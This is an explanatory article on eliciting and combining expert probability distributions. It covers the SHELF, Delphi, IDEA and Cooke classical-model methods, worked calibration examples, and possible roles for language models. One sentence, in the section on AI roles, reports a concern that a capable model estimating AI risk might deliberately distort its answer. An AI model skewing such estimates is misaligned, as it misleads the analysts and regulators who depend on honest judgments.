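# Expert Priors from AI Systems: Eliciting, Combining and Validating Judgments Where No Data Exist

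## What is an expert prior, and what does "no data" mean?

An expert prior is a probability distribution that expresses what specialists believe about an unknown quantity before anyone has taken data on that quantity into account. Analysts use expert priors when a decision must be made before measurements are available, or when no measurement is possible. *Uncertain Judgements*, a widely cited book by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, gives the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks as cases where analysts have little to go on besides expert knowledge. Elicitation is the process of turning that knowledge into a distribution. For most of its history, the knowledge came from people. Researchers now also question AI systems, and how far to rely on their answers remains unsettled.

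The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are a good example. Several countries are already planning or building surge barriers and sea walls, and their engineers need to know how much the ice will add to sea level by 2100. Nobody can measure that today, and computer simulations of the ice give widely different results. *Neural posterior inference with state-space models for calibrating ice sheet simulators* (McCormack and Cressie, 2025) reports that the largest collection of Antarctic simulations gives a rise of 7 to 12 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are low and 20 to 53 centimetres if they are high. Most of the spread comes from differences in the ice-flow models, such as their physics and starting conditions.

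*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) combines the judgments of 22 experts, gathered in 2018 at two-day workshops in the United States and the United Kingdom. Satellites had by then observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, too short a time to separate natural fluctuation from a response to warming. Each expert judged how snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea would change along two fixed warming paths. If warming levels off at 2 °C above the preindustrial average, the combined judgments give a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 26 centimetres by 2100, with a range of 3 to 81. If warming reaches 5 °C, the median is 51 centimetres and the range is 7 to 178.

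### How to read such a distribution

The figures 7, 51 and 178 are quantiles, values that divide a distribution at stated probabilities. The 5% quantile is 7 centimetres, so the combined judgment is that there is a 5% chance the ice will contribute less than that. The 50% quantile, or median, is 51 centimetres. The 95% quantile is 178 centimetres, which leaves a 5% chance of a larger contribution. The range from 7 to 178 centimetres is a 90% credible interval, meaning that it is judged to contain the true value with 90% probability. The interval is lopsided, with its upper end 127 centimetres above the median and its lower end only 44 below, which matters to anyone choosing the height of a sea wall.

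An expert's 90% intervals may not contain the true value 90% of the time. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. An analyst can measure both only on questions with known answers. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reports that the glaciologists answered 16 such questions from their own field. A well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should have contained the true value for about 14 of the 16 questions.

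People are often overconfident in the intervals they give. The review *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) cites studies in which as few as 65% of stated 95% intervals contained the true value. One reason may be that few people think in quantiles. In a small classroom experiment from the same review, participants chose an upper limit for how long a taxi ride to Heathrow would take. One group was first asked for a limit they were 95% confident in, and the other for a limit they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes.

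The width of a credible interval can also reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses the standard terms, aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Identical components wear out at different times, for example, and more data will describe that variation better without removing it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as the unknown failure rate of a new technology, and research can reduce it. With a bent coin, you do not know how strongly it favours heads, which is epistemic, and even if you did, you could not predict the next toss, which is aleatory. For the ice sheets, year-to-year fluctuation is aleatory, while whether tall Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse under their own weight in a warmer world is mostly epistemic.

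Kutej and Rass keep a separate category for ignorance, where nobody understands the possible outcomes or mechanisms well enough to give even a plausible range. Elicitation assumes that the experts know more than that, but a distribution from an expert who is guessing looks much the same as one from an expert who knows the field.

### Three senses of "no data"

The glaciologists had plenty of evidence about ice but no observations of the quantity itself. Such observations can be missing for different reasons.

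Sometimes "no data" means that the event has never happened, although people would notice if it did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes catastrophic misuse of AI this way. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but the disasters that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented. The estimate is also meant to help prevent the event that would test it.

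In other cases the data will arrive, but too late for the decision. A company may seek approval for a cancer drug after following trial patients for only a few years, when the drug's value depends on how many of them will be alive after ten years. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) weighs such drugs' benefits against their cost, and it often relies on clinicians' estimates of long-term survival. The NICE Decision Support Unit's *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes*, by Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), recommends how to obtain those estimates and notes that most NICE appraisals have not used a structured method. The estimates can be checked later, as patients' records accumulate. For *Why TSD26 Matters*, staff of Costello Medical Consulting collected clinicians' survival estimates from appraisals published between 2020 and 2023 for four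 common cancers, to find out how accurate they had been.

Some quantities are latent, meaning that no observation could reveal them directly. One example is the probability that an attacker with specified skills and tools breaks into a specified, defended network. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, point out that this is a rate under a set of assumptions, and that any single attack is compatible with many different rates. A successful break-in would be likely if the true rate were 90%, but it would still happen one time in five if the rate were 20%. Repeating the attack would help only if attacker and defender stayed the same, but in practice both adapt.

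Only the first two situations resemble forecasting. A forecaster states a probability, and a scoring rule later compares it with the outcome. Under the common squared-error rule, a forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happens gets a penalty of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while one who gave it 10% gets 0.81. Over many questions, the totals separate good forecasters from bad ones. For rare disasters this is still possible in principle, but it takes a very long time. If the disaster doesn't happen, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% both get penalties too close to zero to rank them. A latent quantity has no outcome to score, so any test of the estimate has to be indirect.

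The sea-level example does not fit neatly into one of these situations. People in 2100 will be able to measure how much the ice sheets have contributed, which suggests data that come too late. But the experts judged the contribution along two fixed temperature paths, which the researchers chose so that glaciologists would not also have to judge how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The world will follow at most one of these paths, and probably neither exactly. Lorenz and Fritz therefore class sea-level rise under a specified scenario as latent. That seems right by definition, though perhaps a little strict. If warming did end up close to 2 °C and the ice had added 150 centimetres, few people would say that the experts' range of 3 to 81 centimetres had not been tested.

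### Why the answer can depend almost entirely on the prior

When observations do exist, an analyst combines them with the prior by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, a distribution that expresses what is believed once the data have been taken into account:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. With abundant data, the likelihood outweighs the prior, so two people who start with different priors end up with similar beliefs, but they may still disagree when data are scarce.

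Suppose that engineers test a new safety device ten times and it never fails. What is its failure rate? For rates, statisticians often use the beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. A Beta(a, b) prior carries roughly the weight of a + b imaginary earlier trials, of which a ended in failure, and its mean is a / (a + b). After k failures in n real trials the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

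(a + k) / (a + b + n).

One analyst claims to know nothing about a device's failure rate and chooses Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Another knows from long experience that similar devices fail about once in a thousand uses and chooses Beta(1, 999). After ten trials without a failure, the first analyst's mean estimate of the failure rate is 1/12, or 8.3%, and the second's is 1/1010, or 0.1%.

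| Mean failure rate | With a Beta(1, 1) prior | With a Beta(1, 999) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 50% | 0.1% |
| After 10 trials, 0 failures | 8.3% | 0.099% |
| After 1,000 trials, 0 failures | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| After 10,000 trials, 0 failures | 0.010% | 0.009% |

Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly on identical evidence, and their answers differ by a factor of 84. If the regulator tolerates a failure rate of 1%, the first analyst would reject the device and the second would approve it. Their uncertainty ranges also overlap little. The first analyst's posterior gives a 5% chance that the failure rate is above 24%, while the second's gives a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. Ten trials without a failure are weak evidence, because a device that fails 8.3% of the time would pass all ten 42% of the time.

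No prior in the present example is free of opinion. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) notes that analysts often choose a "non-informative" prior, one with minimal influence on the posterior. The flat Beta(1, 1) implies an even chance that the device fails more than half the time, which hardly any engineer would accept. Switching to Beta(0.5, 0.5), another conventional neutral choice, lowers the posterior mean by almost half, to 4.5%.

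The lower rows of the table show that the two analysts practically agree after 10,000 trials. Those trials are missing for a disaster that has never happened, a drug that needs approval this year, or an attack that nobody can repeat under fixed conditions, so the decision depends on the prior. The second analyst's estimate of 0.1% is much better if the new device resembles the old ones. If it does not, the estimate is badly overconfident, and ten trials will not reveal the mistake.

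### Who supplies the prior, and where AI might come in

An elicitation involves at least three roles. The expert knows the subject. The facilitator runs the session, asks the questions and guards against bias. The analyst turns the answers into a distribution and uses it. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, adds a statistician, who trains the expert in probability and gives feedback, and notes that one person may fill several roles. A scientist who writes down a prior for her own model fills all of them. The roles were more separate in the ice-sheet study, where glaciologists gave the judgments and Aspinall and Cooke, who were not among them, analysed the data. Structured methods such as SHELF, Delphi and Cooke's classical model set rules for how these people work together.

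Most proposals to bring AI into this process concern language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in text. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, at each step computing a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. These probabilities are about wording. When the model writes that an event has a 90% chance of happening, the 90% is part of the text it has produced, and only testing can show whether such statements are calibrated. Its estimates also depend heavily on what its training text contained.

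An AI system might do any of three jobs. It might help human experts answer, for instance by asking them questions as a facilitator would, or by turning a remark in ordinary language into a distribution that the expert can inspect and correct. It might combine the answers of several experts. In Lorenz and Fritz's experiments, a language model acts as mediator, summarising a panel's estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to anyone. Or it might answer in place of the experts. Lorenz and Fritz also test this, using language models as the panelists, and one of their tests reruns the ice-sheet study. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asks eleven language models directly for quantities such as disease prevalence and labour-market figures, each with a 95% credible interval.

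The three jobs carry different risks. An expert can object if her judgment is misrepresented, and a panel can reject a poor summary, but once a language model has replaced the experts, there may be nobody able to spot a bad number. Replacement also offers the largest potential savings, though. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report considered specialists, skilled general forecasters and simulated experts as sources of judgment. They noted that people who understand both a risk domain and AI are rare and expensive. Some wanted to find out whether language models could fill the gap, while others worried that the evidence for using them this way was thin. Jackson and colleagues add that when the risk comes from AI, a language model estimating it belongs to the same class of system as the one being assessed, and a more capable model might be both aware enough to distort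 its answer and inclined to do so.

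## How do SHELF, Delphi and Cooke's classical model produce a distribution?

In all the established elicitation methods, each expert first works alone, answering numerical questions about the unknown quantity. The methods differ mainly in what happens next. In SHELF, the experts meet and agree on a single distribution. In Delphi, they stay apart, but each sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst scores every expert on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and a formula turns the scores into weights for combining the experts' answers.

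Much of the procedure exists to limit common errors of judgment. Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little, as a doctor might after seeing a computer model's forecast of her patients' survival. Availability means judging something likely because examples come easily to mind, such as one patient who lived far longer than anyone expected. Both tend to make experts overconfident. In a group, a senior or forceful member can also pull everyone else's numbers towards his own.

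The psychology behind this list is less settled than it may look. The NICE Decision Support Unit cites a 2008 critique by Kynn, who noticed that writers on elicitation kept relying on experiments from the 1970s and neglected later work in which the same psychologists softened their conclusions. The Unit still keeps the precautions because most of them are good practice whether or not a particular bias is present.

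### SHELF

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. The NICE Decision Support Unit has adapted it for estimating long-term survival, and the adapted protocol shows the steps clearly. In the earlier example of a cancer drug with only a few years of trial data, the question is what share of patients will be alive after ten years.

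The session starts with training, because few clinicians have had to express an opinion as a probability distribution. The facilitator explains quartiles and the common biases, then runs a practice exercise on real survival data with the later years hidden. After the experts answer, they see the hidden years and can judge how well their ranges matched the data.

Each expert also receives an evidence dossier that neutrally summarizes the trial, related studies and death rates in the general population. This helps the experts rely less on memory, and so less on their most striking cases. The dossier should not itself anchor their judgments, however. The Decision Support Unit would, where feasible, exclude experts who have already seen a statistical model's extrapolation of the survival curve.

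Each expert then writes down five numbers without talking to the other experts or to the facilitator, who suggests no values at this stage. The experts start with the lowest and highest plausible values, because an expert who began with a best estimate might anchor on it and set the limits too close to it. They then write down the median, followed by the two quartiles. The lower quartile splits the range between the lower limit and the median into two parts that seem equally likely, and the upper quartile does the same above the median. This gives four intervals, each with a probability of 25%. As a check, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine a prize for naming the interval that contains the true value. Anyone who would clearly rather bet on one of the four should adjust the numbers.

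The Decision Support Unit gives a hypothetical set of answers from three experts:

| Share of patients still alive | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower plausible limit | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Lower quartile | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Upper plausible limit | 20% | 15% | 30% |

Some experts find it easier to use the roulette method, in which they place chips in bins. The facilitator divides the possible values into bins, perhaps 0 to 5%, 5 to 10% and so on, and the expert distributes 20 chips among them. Each chip represents a probability of 5%, and the expert can see the distribution take shape. But the facilitator has to choose the bins beforehand, which can require knowing roughly what the expert thinks. If the bins are too wide, all the chips may end up in one of them. The Decision Support Unit therefore prefers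 to start with quartiles.

A few numbers are not yet a full distribution, so the software looks for a curve that comes close to them. Suppose that an expert gives probability pᵢ to the true value being at most xᵢ. For a family of curves with adjustable parameters θ, let F(xᵢ; θ) be the same probability according to the curve. The software picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared differences:

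R(θ) = Σ (pᵢ − F(xᵢ; θ))²

A normal curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3% matches all three of Expert A's quartiles. It gives a 1% chance that the share is below 3% and a 1% chance that it is above 17%. Expert A hears these figures and can object, for example if 18% seems realistic. In practice the analyst would probably use a beta distribution, which cannot go below zero or above 100%, but the procedure is the same.

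The beta distribution can also help reveal overconfidence, because its two parameters add up to an equivalent number of observed cases. The Decision Support Unit describes an expert who puts the median at 5% and is 99% certain that the share of patients who survive lies between 3% and 7%. The best-fitting curve is about Beta(48, 900), equivalent to following 948 patients and seeing 48 survive. A clinician who has treated 60 such patients may want to reconsider that certainty. The comparison doesn't prove overconfidence, since an expert also knows things about the disease that can't be expressed as a number of patients.

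Next, the facilitator shows everyone's answers and opens the discussion. Small differences need little discussion, because few people could explain why their median is 10% and not 13%. The Decision Support Unit suggests looking for cases where one expert gives at least a 25% probability to values that another has ruled out. In the table, Expert C gives a 25% chance to shares above 20%, whereas Expert B considers anything above 15% implausible. The facilitator would ask B to justify that limit and C to respond. B may be relying on an assumption or a study that the others find irrelevant.

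The experts may still disagree afterwards, and nobody has to give up an opinion. The facilitator asks them to imagine a rational, impartial observer who has read the dossier and followed the whole discussion. This observer may find some arguments better supported than others. The group then agrees on the probabilities the observer would give, for instance that the share is at most 10%, at most 15%, or above 20%. If the experts still disagree widely, the observer would be quite uncertain, so the distribution should be wide.

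The software fits a curve to the agreed probabilities, and the group tests it at both ends. The observer should be willing to rule out values below the curve's 1% quantile or above its 99% quantile. If not, the curve is too narrow. If the observer would also rule out everything below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile, the curve is too wide. The group can change its probabilities and refit the curve until it seems right.

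SHELF protects against a dominant member mainly by recording private judgments before anyone speaks, and the facilitator has to draw out the quieter experts. Even so, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report for the health-economics society ISPOR, warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. They accept that the impartial observer helps, but only if the facilitator is experienced. Readers can partly check for this narrowing by comparing the agreed distribution with the spread of the initial private judgments.

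### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. It keeps the experts apart to limit the influence of dominant members, which is a more radical approach than SHELF's. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lists anonymity, feedback and iteration as Delphi's three principles in the slides for its *Delphi Study on Food Safety Priorities*. Each expert answers a questionnaire. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and everyone answers again. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change an estimate without embarrassment, and they don't know which answers came from the most famous person on the panel.

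Delphi began as a way of surveying opinion, and many Delphi studies produce no probabilities. In an EFSA study, for example, 88 experts from 30 countries proposed 240 topics for food-safety work and then rated them over two further rounds. To obtain a distribution, the organisers have to ask for quantiles or probabilities in each round and need a rule for when to stop. Delphi users traditionally continue until the group reaches consensus, but Soares and colleagues found no agreed definition of consensus. For single values, researchers have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement.

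EFSA's version, which specialists call probabilistic Delphi, avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging whatever distributions the experts hold at the end. Soares and colleagues describe a small application to advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Three specialists estimated how many patients with a particular mutation would develop certain secondary tumours within a set time. In the second round, they saw each other's anonymous judgments and reasons and revised their own. The researchers then averaged the three final distributions.

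Delphi's anonymity has drawbacks. Written reasons are often brief, and an expert who disagrees with one cannot easily question its author. The organisers also cannot tell how much thought each expert gave the answers. For these reasons the NICE Decision Support Unit considers Delphi suitable for survival estimates only if a facilitator interviews each expert individually. The interviews remove much of the convenience of a questionnaire, though a program that could conduct them well might restore some of it.

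### IDEA: private answers with a discussion in between

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines Delphi's private rounds with a discussion like SHELF's. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it as a modified Delphi procedure that a team can run by email and teleconference on a modest budget. The guide recommends 10 to 20 participants, although most of the gain from adding people comes with the first 6 to 12.

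In the first round, each expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible value of a quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between their limits. Here too, asking for the limits first reduces anchoring on the best guess.

Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to put the answers on a common scale, typically 80% or 90%. With best guess B, lower limit L, upper limit U, stated confidence C and target level S, the adjusted limits are

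lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

If an expert gives a lower limit of 10, an upper limit of 60 and a best guess of 30, with 60% confidence, then at the 80% level the lower limit becomes 30 − 20 × 80/60, or about 3, and the upper limit becomes 30 + 30 × 80/60 = 70. Hemming and colleagues justify asking for a confidence level, despite this adjustment, by citing an earlier experiment in which experts were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves.

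A facilitator then leads a discussion in which the experts see all the estimates under code names. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these.

In an example from Hemming and colleagues, participants estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave 0.50 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group average was 10.16. After a discussion, three people changed their answers, including the one who had guessed so high, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14.

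SHELF and IDEA users disagree about when experts should see the evidence. In SHELF, experts get the dossier beforehand so that they don't have to rely on memory. For IDEA, Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background information until after the first round, because experts may anchor on any number it contains, even an irrelevant one. The better choice probably depends on the panel, since specialists who know the literature would lose little by waiting, while a mixed group may need the dossier to give useful judgments.

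The final step in IDEA is usually to average the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits. This is simple but can mislead when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert estimates a percentage with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 5, 15 and 25, and another gives 40, 50 and 60. The averages are 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, but each expert gives a probability of only about 13% to the interval from 22.5 to 42.5. Averaging the two probability distributions instead produces a curve with two humps and a 90% interval from about 6 to 59, which shows that the experts disagree. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is debated.

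Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the IDEA protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much AI systems add to the risk of cyberattacks, one step of an attack at a time.

### Cooke's classical model

SHELF, Delphi and IDEA in its basic form give no direct evidence on whether a particular expert's probabilities are any good. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book, uses seed questions to provide that evidence. The experts give their judgments privately, although they may meet beforehand to clarify the questions.

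The best seed questions are predictions from the same field that resolve soon after the session. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel that meets in November to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The analyst can also ask the panel about recent vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. If no such data are coming, the analyst uses existing results that the experts are unlikely to know. When a parasite had only just appeared in one oyster species, researchers asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the first. The method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions of interest, so poorly matched seed questions weaken the result. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while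 Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel answering up to 35 questions of interest.

**The calibration score.** For every question, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many seed questions about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between that and the median, and so on. The analyst counts the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) and measures how far they are from p with a quantity called relative information:

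I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when observed and expected shares are identical and grows as they diverge. With M seed questions, the analyst computes 2M × I(s, p). If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how much such counts vary by chance. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a statistic at least as large as the observed one:

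Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2M × I(s, p))

Two experts, D and E, each answer ten seed questions. Eight of D's 90% intervals contain the true answer, with one answer falling below the interval and one above. Four of E's intervals contain it, with three answers below and three above. Each term in the table is 20 × s × ln(s/p).

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | D's share | D's term | E's share | E's term |
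|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.386 | 0.3 | 10.751 |
| From the 5% quantile to the median | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.942 | 0.2 | −3.244 |
| From the median to the 95% quantile | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.942 | 0.2 | −3.244 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.386 | 0.3 | 10.751 |
| Statistic (sum of the terms) | | | 0.888 | | 15.014 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.0018 |

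E's ranges are far too narrow, and a well-calibrated expert would score this low about twice in a thousand attempts. Low scores are common. Of the 322 experts that Hanea and Nane tabulate from studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

The score is much less precise than its decimal places make it look. With ten questions, D's score is the highest possible, because the expected count of half an answer in each tail can't occur. An expert whose 90% intervals contained exactly nine of the ten answers would get 0.68 at most, which is less than D got with eight. The chi-squared curve is also a poor approximation for so few questions. No other result comes closer to the expected shares than D's, so the exact probability of a deviation at least that large is 1, not 0.83.

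Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% intervals and differed only in four medians. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between scores that are all above about 0.05. That caution does not apply to the gap between 0.83 and 0.0018, because 0.0018 is well below 0.05.

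**The information score.** An expert could catch most answers by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst sets up a background range. It runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends by 10% of its length at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of this range that lies in the expert's i-th interval, the information score is

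Inf = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

An expert's information score on a question is zero if their quantiles match a flat distribution over the whole range. The analyst averages the scores over the questions. For a percentage with a background range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The score depends on more than the width of the 90% interval. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert has put almost half of the probability between 15 and 17.

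**The weight.** An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off α:

w = Cal × Inf if Cal ≥ α, and otherwise 0

Suppose D's ranges have an average information score of 0.55 and E's have an average of 1.15. A third expert, F, also has an information score of 1.15. F's observed shares are (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), which give a calibration score of 0.39.

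| | Expert D | Expert E | Expert F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 | 0.39 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.002 | 0.454 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 50.0% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 50.1% | 0% | 49.9% |

E is as informative as F but has almost no influence. F gets nearly the same weight as D despite having half the calibration score, because F's ranges are more informative. As Cooke intended, information matters mainly among experts with similar calibration, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or more, while the information scores of the 322 experts ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81.

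The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If fₑ(x) is expert e's probability density for the unknown quantity, the combined density is f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x), with the weights wₑ scaled to add up to 1. The analyst can treat the result as one more expert and score it on the same seed questions.

The cut-off is there to encourage honest answers, unlike a conventional significance level. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that without it, an expert might gain weight by stating something other than their real beliefs. With it, honest quantiles give the best expected score in the long run. This argument does not determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best.

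This often leaves several experts with no weight, including some with good scores. Cooke argues that they have not been rejected, since the other experts' answers may already reflect their knowledge. The unweighted experts' answers also affect the background range, and therefore the information scores.

In Cooke's model, reputation gives a senior expert no extra weight, and overconfidence automatically lowers an expert's weight. However, the weights do not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Soares and colleagues add that an expert who is well informed but has a stake in the answer can receive the most weight, because seed questions test knowledge and not motives.

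*Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) describes a large application of the method, in which experts estimated how much of the illness from 40 hazards comes from food, water, animals and other sources. The researchers wrote 41 seed questions, 13 of which applied to each combination of hazard and region. During training, they showed experts how many of their 90% intervals had contained the true answer, and invited those who had missed too often to widen their ranges before the real questions began.

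### What official guidance recommends

Food-safety agencies have done much to make these methods routine. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers the Sheffield method, Delphi and Cooke's method. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, still taught those three to EFSA's staff and experts, along with a semi-formal method for smaller tasks within existing working groups. Cooke lists among the uses of his model a joint project of the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on uncertainty in computer codes that estimate the consequences of reactor accidents.

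Health bodies have been more reluctant to recommend a single method. The NICE Decision Support Unit accepts SHELF, IDEA, Cooke's model and a protocol from Britain's Medical Research Council, in which experts judge privately and the analyst averages their distributions with equal weights. Soares and colleagues say the choice should depend on the decision being made. When there is little evidence, as with rare diseases, they suggest SHELF or another method that includes discussion, because experts can learn from one another. If the purpose is to decide whether further research is worth funding, they are wary of consensus methods, which may hide disagreement that research could resolve. If experts have had little training in probability, they advise against methods that depend on quantiles, including Cooke's.

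## How accurate are human expert panels?

Of these methods, only Cooke's classical model has a large public record of accuracy, because each of its studies includes seed questions. This makes it hard to choose among the methods by accuracy, but the record gives the clearest picture of how accurate human panels are, and so of what an AI system would have to match.

### Most experts fail the test, but panels do better

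*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies from 2006 onwards. The 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields, which included volcanoes, airport safety and the effect of Brexit on food prices. Panels ranged from 4 to 48 experts.

Most of these experts were badly calibrated. According to the study's supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, only 140 of the 530 (26%) reached a calibration score of 0.05, whereas about 500 would have if all had been well calibrated. The best and worst scores within a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more, although most panels had one or two experts with acceptable scores.

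Panels do much better when the analyst averages the experts' distributions with equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists results for 33 of the studies, and the averaged distribution scored above 0.05 in all but one. Overconfident experts often put their narrow ranges in different places, so the average covers a wider range than any one expert's distribution. Averaging the experts' quantiles instead, as IDEA users often do, gave a score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

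Averaging experts' best guesses can also give inaccurate estimates. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average of medians much more than they raise the median of a combined distribution.

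Across 570 such predictions, averaging medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for distributions and combining them properly. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, and that figure probably overstates their benefit, because the same questions were also used to set the weights. Even with performance weights, the median was within 10% of the true value for only 94 of 569 questions.

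Larger panels do not fix bad point estimates. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with at least ten experts each and found that occasional misses were so large that the average percentage error did not stabilise as he added estimates. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports a similar excess of very large errors in 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates.

### What performance weights add

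Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each study's seed questions to set these weights and the rest to compare them with equal weights. For a study with ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they made the comparison 45 times and averaged the scores.

Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, 42 or more wins would occur by chance less than once in five million times. The individual tests are crude, however, so only the pattern across many studies means much. When only two questions remain for testing, a panel whose 90% ranges contain both answers scores 0.94 for calibration if one answer is above the panel's median and the other below, but 0.36 if both are on the same side.

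A win here means a higher product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, performance weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights made up for this with narrower ranges. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, they roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to halving the width of the 90% interval. Whether narrower ranges are better depends on the decision. An engineer designing a sea wall might prefer the wider range, because a range that misses the truth could do great harm.

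The weights can also be unstable. The 2018 ice-sheet study had 16 seed questions, which gives 560 possible sets of 13. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight with at least one of these sets, and for seven of the eight the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions were used. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights beat equal weights on the full set of seed questions but scored less than half as well on questions left out of the weighting. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

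### The dispute over seed questions

Critics doubt both the size of this advantage and its relevance to the questions that matter. Robert Clemen began the argument about size in 2008 by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the others and testing them on the removed question. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

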